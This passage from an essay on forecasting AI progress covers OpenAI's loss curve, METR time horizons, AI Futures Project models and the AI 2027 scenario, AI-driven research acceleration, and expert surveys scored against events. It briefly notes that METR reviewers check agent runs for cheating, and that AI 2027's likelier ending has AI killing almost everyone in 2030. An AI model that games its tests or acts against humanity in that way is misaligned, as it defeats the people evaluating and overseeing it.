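Here A and α are constants. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss above the minimum shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. For the fall to become seven times as fast, the logarithm of the yearly growth factor must rise at least sevenfold, unless the formula itself has changed.

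Applying this to the growth rate of 10.7x implies that effective compute is now growing about 20 million-fold a year, which is absurd. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's pretraining had been growing only 1.5x a year before the break, the new rate would be about 18x, which is still fast but not far above the measured trend for the industry.

There is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress then came mostly from later stages of training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is right that the newest models show no plateau, but the same record contains a long flat stretch before them.

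The simplest explanation may be that OpenAI caught up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that the break coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated methods, and used computing power that was already available. The fast decline would then end once those methods had all been applied.

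Some of the break could also come from the way OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into pieces after GPT-4, which can change the average loss per piece. But it did so long before the break in February 2026, so this cannot easily explain the break.

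Measures of ability show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), Nostalgebraist argues that each leading company roughly doubled its rate of progress once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025, and then continued at a steady pace.

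Nostalgebraist suspects that both breaks came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. Others attribute the second break to AI systems helping with AI research. Such help should keep increasing the growth rate in Davidson's model, but a change of training method might raise it only once.

Neither a permanent speedup nor a catch-up by OpenAI fits a constant rate of growth, but they affect the forecast date differently. If effective compute had grown 10.7x a year since 2020, it would have covered about 6.2 of the twelve orders of magnitude by early 2026. The rest would take another 5.7 years at the same rate, or 2.8 years if the number of orders of magnitude gained per year had permanently doubled. If OpenAI was only catching up, there is little reason to change the date. There is less than a year of data since the break, which is too little to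 tell which explanation is right.

Even a reliable trend in loss would cover only part of AI progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about the same. o3 scored higher on an index of capabilities (149 versus 127), largely because of reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, shows Anthropic's own loss curve falling and also warns that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

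Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated that, among downloadable models with the same pretraining loss, scores still rose about half as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. It is uncertain whether this holds for the leading companies' private models, but if it does, a forecast based only on pretraining would miss about half of their progress.

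It is also not known how low the loss must be for a machine to do a particular job. Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. In 2025, Epoch AI made a similar point about computation when it declined to forecast general AI from its own trends because it could not tell how much more scaling would be needed. It said scaling had so far brought little improvement on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem without human help. Within about a year, AI systems were producing major new proofs.

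## Forecasts based on measured AI performance: time horizons and AI 2027

The AI Futures Project anchors its estimates of how much computation a milestone requires on a trend in existing systems' test results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that by 2025 such results had become better evidence for these estimates than comparisons with the brain.

Most tests don't suit this purpose because their scores can't exceed 100% and the best systems soon come close. The project chose METR's time horizon, which has no upper limit.

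### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
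2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software marks the results, and reviewers check for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task lengths at which it passes through 50% and 80%.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / 50% horizon)^β)

A larger β means that success drops more sharply as tasks get longer. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. These estimates imply a β of about 0.6 and a predicted 70% chance of success on a three-hour task.

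The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works on it, which is usually several times less. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

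From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every 196 days, or roughly seven months. Since 2024 it has doubled about every four months. The speed-up that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models also appears in METR's horizons. Reasoning models made a single jump and then progressed two to three times as fast as other models.

The longest horizons are the least certain. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the others. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project's forecasting with Eli Lifland, worried that METR would almost entirely stop measuring horizons by 2027, because building long tasks and timing people on them costs so much. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving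 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that METR was finding capabilities relevant to AI R&D harder to measure.

The time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on large programming jobs that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on typical work inside AI companies. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 20 equals about 17 months of progress. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and the people METR times know little about the surrounding project. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

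### From a horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The forecasters have to decide what time horizon such a system would have in order to predict when one will arrive.

They have little evidence to go on. Kokotajlo asked in December 2025 whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed. The table shows how much the answer matters. It starts from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026 and counts 2,000 hours as a working year. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

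| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doublings that get quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Early 2030 | Mid-2028 | Late 2027 |
| 1 year | Mid-2032 | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| 3 years | Early 2033 | Early 2030 | Mid-2028 |
| 100 years | Early 2036 | Late 2031 | Late 2028 |

The forecasters favour quickening doublings on theoretical grounds. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. The quickening doublings in the table reach it after 40 months, in mid-2029.

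Under this assumption, the required horizon matters much less, but the date depends on how fast the doublings speed up. Past data give little support for any speed-up. METR found that steady doubling fitted the records from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. In December 2025, switching Kokotajlo's version of the model to steady doubling moved its forecast for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. With steady doubling at the recent rate of once every four months, the forecast was 2030.

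As well as extending the horizon, the full model converts the required horizon into effective compute, allows for slower growth in hardware and research staff, and, like Davidson's model, lets AI speed up AI research. The forecasters run it many times with different inputs, then adjust the result by judgement. They acknowledge that many of the inputs are intuitive guesses.

### Coding speed-up and revenue

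By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were dissatisfied with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they doubted that any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder and added two other anchors.

The one they prefer is coding speed-up, or "uplift": how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. A value of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method extrapolates the excess over 1:

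months to wait = doubling time × log₂((required speed-up − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2x, the required speed-up at 20x and the doubling time at five months. The excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. That takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

The required speed-up is easier to guess than the required horizon, and errors in it affect the forecast less. Raising it to 32x, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. The present speed-up is much harder to estimate. METR's experiment in early 2025 found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. A later round suggested a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR (2026) considered this very weak evidence. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, and METR could not reliably time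 people who ran several AI agents at once.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. In an April 2026 survey, its staff reported an average speed-up of 4x. The company also said its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this increase implied a speed-up of more than 2x for researchers, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

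If the present speed-up is 1.04x and the excess over 1x doubles every five months, the wait is 44 months, until spring 2030. If the speed-up is 4x and the excess doubles every three and a half months, the wait is nine months, until May 2027. The doubling time is also partly a judgement. In Anthropic's surveys, the speed-up rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the excess doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

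For the revenue anchor, the forecasters extrapolate the leading AI developer's revenue and guess what it will be when the company first has an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company uses to serve customers. Its growth has been uneven, at 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 8x in early 2026 for the leading companies (Todd 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). The project's December forecast included a cruder calculation, in which revenue of $20 billion grew 4.1x a year and reached $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. Growth of 8x a year would bring that forward to early 2030.

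Forecasts based on time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder when they used Kokotajlo's inputs. Lifland and his co-authors found this surprising and somewhat encouraging. But the same person chose all the inputs, and the same model projected the growth in computing power behind all three dates. The revenue method also measures AI ability with a version of the index that the forecasters used to adjust the doubling time for coding speed-up. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that their existing views might still have influenced their choices.

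If three forecasts have independent errors of equal size, averaging them reduces the typical error by 42%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 7%. Nobody knows the correlation, but it is probably high, so the agreement between the forecasts is weak evidence that the date is right. The agreement does show that the forecast no longer depends entirely on METR's tasks.

### Scoring AI 2027

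The project is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025. In it, AI comes close to automating coding in early 2027, then speeds up AI research so much that within about a year there is superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task. The scenario has two endings. In the one the project thought more likely, AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

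AI 2027's date was not quite the team's median forecast. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. That median had moved later by publication, but moving the story to 2028 would have meant a lot of rewriting, and most of the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years.

The scenario contains many numerical predictions, so its writers could check it early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, gave each prediction a pace of 1 if reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. For example, in the scenario, leading companies were worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, which is about a third of the scenario's pace.

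In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They had grouped similar predictions into categories and averaged across the categories, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the type of average. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this was a worse guide.

Some of the scores depended on corrections to the forecast. The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project originally published, which contained an error. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

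*AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, but its forecast of that effect did badly. The graders' estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario, which they had since decided was too high. An average pace of 65% can therefore hide very slow progress on the mechanism the scenario depends on most.

In August the forecasters raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. They also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. They did not score the computing budget of the largest Chinese company because they had too little data. New data raised the estimated pace, but part of the increase may come from leaving out earlier predictions that had missed.

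A pace can be turned into a date by stretching the rest of the scenario's timeline to match. An estimate made in February, using a pace of 65%, placed the rise from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in hardware and staff moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Stretching the timeline assumes that later events will be delayed in the same proportion as early ones, although the later events depend much more on AI doing research.

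### Why the dates kept moving

The forecasters' median dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The dates below are for the Automated Coder, except in the first row, where Kokotajlo's date is for general AI and Lifland's is for a slightly more capable "superhuman coder".

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Somewhat after 2027 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 |
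| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The delay in December came mostly from rebuilding the model. With Lifland's central inputs, the old version forecast the superhuman coder for January 2027 and the new one for December 2031. About two of the five years came from projecting that AI would speed up research less before that milestone. The old model had wrongly assumed that improvements would not get harder to find, and it had a bug in how it estimated that speedup. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the computation needed for experiments added another. Revised inputs added the last year, including 0.6 years from slower-than-expected growth in the 80% horizon.

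So new measurements explain only about an eighth of the change. Lifland's own median moved by much less than five years because he already distrusted the old model and had used 2030 when it gave the end of 2028.

New data had more influence in April 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that METR's revised tasks and newer models led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though no measurement showed that one year was a better requirement. With steady four-month doublings, that cut alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

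The August changes were smaller and came with the new anchors. The forecasters also specified that their dates now assumed AI developers would go as fast as technically possible, so these dates are not strictly comparable with earlier ones that allowed for delays. The ranges remained very wide. Kokotajlo gave an 80% range of January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland gave June 2027 to October 2070.

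### A faster trend at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff reached this conclusion after spending eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new rate of improvement was 1.9 times the old one on its version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

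Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace.

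If the estimate is right, straight-line forecasts based on the earlier period predict milestones too late. A milestone three years away at the old pace would be 18 months away at a constant doubled pace, and about one year away if the pace also kept doubling every year. It would be just over two years away at 1.4 times the old pace, the figure that includes other developers. A trend fitted to 2026 data already includes some of the speed-up, so adjusting it for the full speed-up would count that part twice.

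Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that if the pace has doubled and growth in computing power hasn't changed, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses two to three. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and computation matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises this to about 10x because new ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff report about 12x. Putting 10x into Kokotajlo's formula in place of 2x cuts the wait for the Automated Coder from 21 months to about five, although her figure covers all research work, not only coding.

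Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The result surprised the AI Futures Project. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The agreement in August between time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue had not indicated that this was coming.

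They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", able to replace all of a company's human researchers, in 2027. A straight-line extrapolation of how well AI chooses and interprets experiments gives July or September 2027. Self-reported speed-ups in research work give mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate. That last date deserves the least trust, because most of the model's simulations failed to predict the acceleration and the date comes from the few that did. They looked for the reason the model failed and reached no firm conclusion.

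METR's evidence covers one company and tasks with clear answers, and METR is unsure how far it applies to other work. The new forecast can be scored by the end of 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow AI development, which would violate its main condition.

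## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters, scored against events

Researchers have also asked people directly when they expect AI to reach certain milestones, as the organisers of the RAND panel did in 1964. Some of the answers can now be scored against events since 2022.

Before such surveys were run regularly, the record was mostly individual predictions. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 of them, made from 1950 onwards, in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). The predictions differed by decades, and the most common ones put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing. Predictions that had already failed looked much like the recent ones. The paper's finding that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's rested on an error. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, later noticed that the data did not record who was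 an expert, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column of their spreadsheet.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace's project, AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted in the first round replied, or about 21%. For the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could find who had published at any of six leading venues the year before, and offered them $50 each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies, or 15%. A check on non-respondents suggested that industry researchers were only about 61% as likely to reply as invitees in general, so the survey may under-represent the companies that build the largest models.

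| Survey | Replies | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts asked each person for three points on a probability curve, such as the years by which the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. It fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The date in the table is the year in which the average reaches 50%, which can differ from the typical respondent's median. Suppose three people give the milestone a 95%, a 45% and a 10% chance by 2047. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the combined date, although two of the three think the milestone will probably come later. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging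 require judgement.

### How the wording changed the date

In the 2023 survey, some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when this would be true of every occupation. The combined forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. This 69-year gap is about five times the 13-year change in the task forecast since the 2022 survey, even though OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys.

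Grace and her co-authors don't know the reason. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had to think about particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of practical obstacles. Some may also have estimated when employers would use the machines, although they were asked to consider only whether the machines could do the work.

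Curve fitting may add to the gap. Half of the people asked about occupations gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their forecasts for the years after 2073 come from extending the fitted curves.

A smaller change in wording also changed the answers. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the year by which the milestone had a given probability of being reached, and the other half for the probability that it would be reached by a given year. For machines that can do every task, the first group's combined date was 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's was 2057, 34 years away. AI Impacts doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight. Grace and her co-authors accept that effects this large are evidence against the accuracy of even the combined answers.

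None of the four dates can be scored yet. The 2016 respondents also gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2025. That year passed without such machines, but this is little evidence for or against a 10% forecast.

### An unsolved mathematical problem

The surveys also cover narrower milestones. The clearest miss was on one of the hardest, AI solving an outstanding mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The median date for this milestone in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, presented in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

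The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is one of the seven. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct the next day.

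If this proof meets the survey's description, the median forecast, which looked 30 years ahead, was 28 years too late. Under Mullins's 30% rule, the forecast would have counted as a success if the proof had come between 2045 and 2063.

Under a strict reading of the survey question, the Riemann proof alone does not settle whether the milestone has been met. In the 2023 survey, the AI receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems and has to "solve one without more input from humans". AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the questions stay almost identical each year, so the 2024 wording was probably the same. But Alpöge gave Claude further input. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

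Other parts of the wording are easier to satisfy. The problem does not have to be a Millennium Prize problem, and the milestone counts as reached once a leading laboratory could build a suitable system within a year, even if it does not build one. Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October 2026, and that in September OpenAI had published an AI solution to another Millennium Prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Even if a fully unaided solution took until 2030, the median would still be 24 years too late.

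Forecasters who gave probabilities for nearer dates also did badly. In 2025, a panel of experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027. They gave 20% by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) and 60% by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Claude's help clearly counts as substantial. Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who expected the result. Gary Marcus, a prominent AI sceptic, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" when he made it in July 2025.

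A stricter version on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), requires the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from 17 people was December 2035. The Riemann proof was not produced by an AI working independently, so that forecast is still open.

Researchers also seem to have misjudged mathematics relative to other work. When AI Impacts asked them in 2023 which occupations would be among the last that machines could take over, their answers fell most often in the category of computing and mathematical jobs.

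### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 on nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. The 169 participants were a mix of specialists in these subjects and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics. Participants debated the questions and could revise their answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a report by the institute, scores the 38 of the 172 questions whose outcomes were known. Four of the 38 were about tests of AI, and the table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

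| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models probably contributed to all four, so it is more reasonable to treat the misses as one large error than as four separate ones. However closely the results were linked, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply at most a 2.3% chance of all four happening.

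The experts were more accurate on AI questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Neither group did better than a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median did not clearly beat the formula either. Many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which are easier to predict by extending a trend, so the result is weaker evidence for extrapolating quantities that are changing fast.

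Forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as the machines did.

Experts do not always predict AI progress more accurately than other forecasters. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, began organising contests to forecast AI test scores in 2021. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that progress on the MATH and MMLU tests outpaced the forecasts, and that in the follow-up contest for 2023, experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

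### The LEAP panel and Todd's scores

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys the same people repeatedly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel includes over 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry, and 60 superforecasters. A separate sample represents the public.

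Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared its forecasts, and his own, with events.

| Quantity | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd's | 32% | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Well below Todd's on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
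| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | About 4% | Range included the result | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for all leading developers | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming-contest problems. AI passed Todd's forecasts for the end of 2026 on both benchmarks a year early.

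Some of the rise in FrontierMath scores during 2026 may come from corrections to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, and a system could hardly have scored 94% on the uncorrected set. But the corrections can't explain the 40% score at the end of 2025, which was already above Todd's forecast for the end of 2026.

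The time-horizon forecast went out of date fastest. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon on record was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

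Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and scored them himself, so his results deserve some caution. He does report failures, counting three of his formal forecasts as within his stated range and two as much too slow. His informal predictions from March 2025 did about as well, with about three on track and three or four too slow. The institute's figures independently support his conclusion about the time horizon.

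A different survey did much better. The 413 participants in a public contest predicted several AI test scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. The median was too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs. Half of the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so this group already believed that AI would progress quickly.

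Timing also helped the respondents, about two-thirds of whom answered after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* shows that, among those who answered earlier, the median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024.

### Where people were early, or right to expect little

Todd thinks AI company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

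AI Forecast Ledger's anonymous tracker, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), gives a harsher picture. By September 2026 it had scored five well-known forecasts and counted four as wrong. Three of these came from company leaders. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The tracker chose especially loud predictions, and its yes-or-no score treats a forecast that comes true six months late the same as one that never comes true. Todd looks at how late the events were, which is more useful for planning.

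Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none. This was fairly easy to get right, since a forecaster only had to assume that little would change. The disagreement over longer-range forecasts is unresolved. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the median LEAP expert expected white-collar employment to grow 2% by 2030, while some industry leaders predicted unemployment of at least 10–20%. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026).

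Revenue grew faster than most people expected, even though the wider economy changed little. Even *AI 2027*, which forecast a somewhat too fast pace overall, put the leading company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd thinks only his own revenue forecast may prove too high.

### Why most forecasts were too slow

Todd's main explanation is that people doubted a recent trend. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could be sure this would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued.

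The time-horizon forecasts fit this explanation well. To rise from 1.5 hours in late April to the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, its average pace from 2019 to 2025. Todd's forecast of six hours would require it to double about every four months, the pace since 2024.

For longer tasks, the experts' forecasts were later than either trend implied. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 1.5 to eight hours takes about 2.4 doublings, which would take until September 2027 at the old pace and February 2027 at the new one. The experts must therefore have expected progress to slow, or perhaps doubted that anyone would be able to measure such long horizons.

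Todd's second explanation is that he read test scores on a linear scale. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but it doubles the number of problems solved. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score of 10% will rise to 20% in the same time, not to 12%. Scores can't go above 100%, so the rule works only for low and middling scores.

Low scores can also hide progress, because a system that solves most of a problem scores the same as one that solves none of it. On ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, the best language models' scores rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. That December, o3 scored about 76%.

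Using the right scale would not have been enough to forecast FrontierMath scores accurately. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 at the end of 2024, and the best score a year later was about 40%. Extending that rise in a straight line gives about 51% for September 2026, and assuming the same percentage growth each year gives about 57%. Both are far below 94%. Most of the error must have come from faster progress and the corrected problems.

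In mathematics, Todd also misjudged what the tests measured. He expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having the new ideas needed for open ones, so he thought a high FrontierMath score was weaker evidence about the Millennium Prize problems than it turned out to be.

He thinks that by the end of 2025 he had corrected for the faster trend and the choice of scale, and that his forecasts improved afterwards. But these explanations cover only 18 months, in which almost every surprise was in the same direction. If progress slowed, they would be bad advice, because a forecaster who trusted the steepest recent trend would predict events too early.

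### When the panel expects AGI

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's forecast for AGI, from the same survey as the time-horizon forecasts. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

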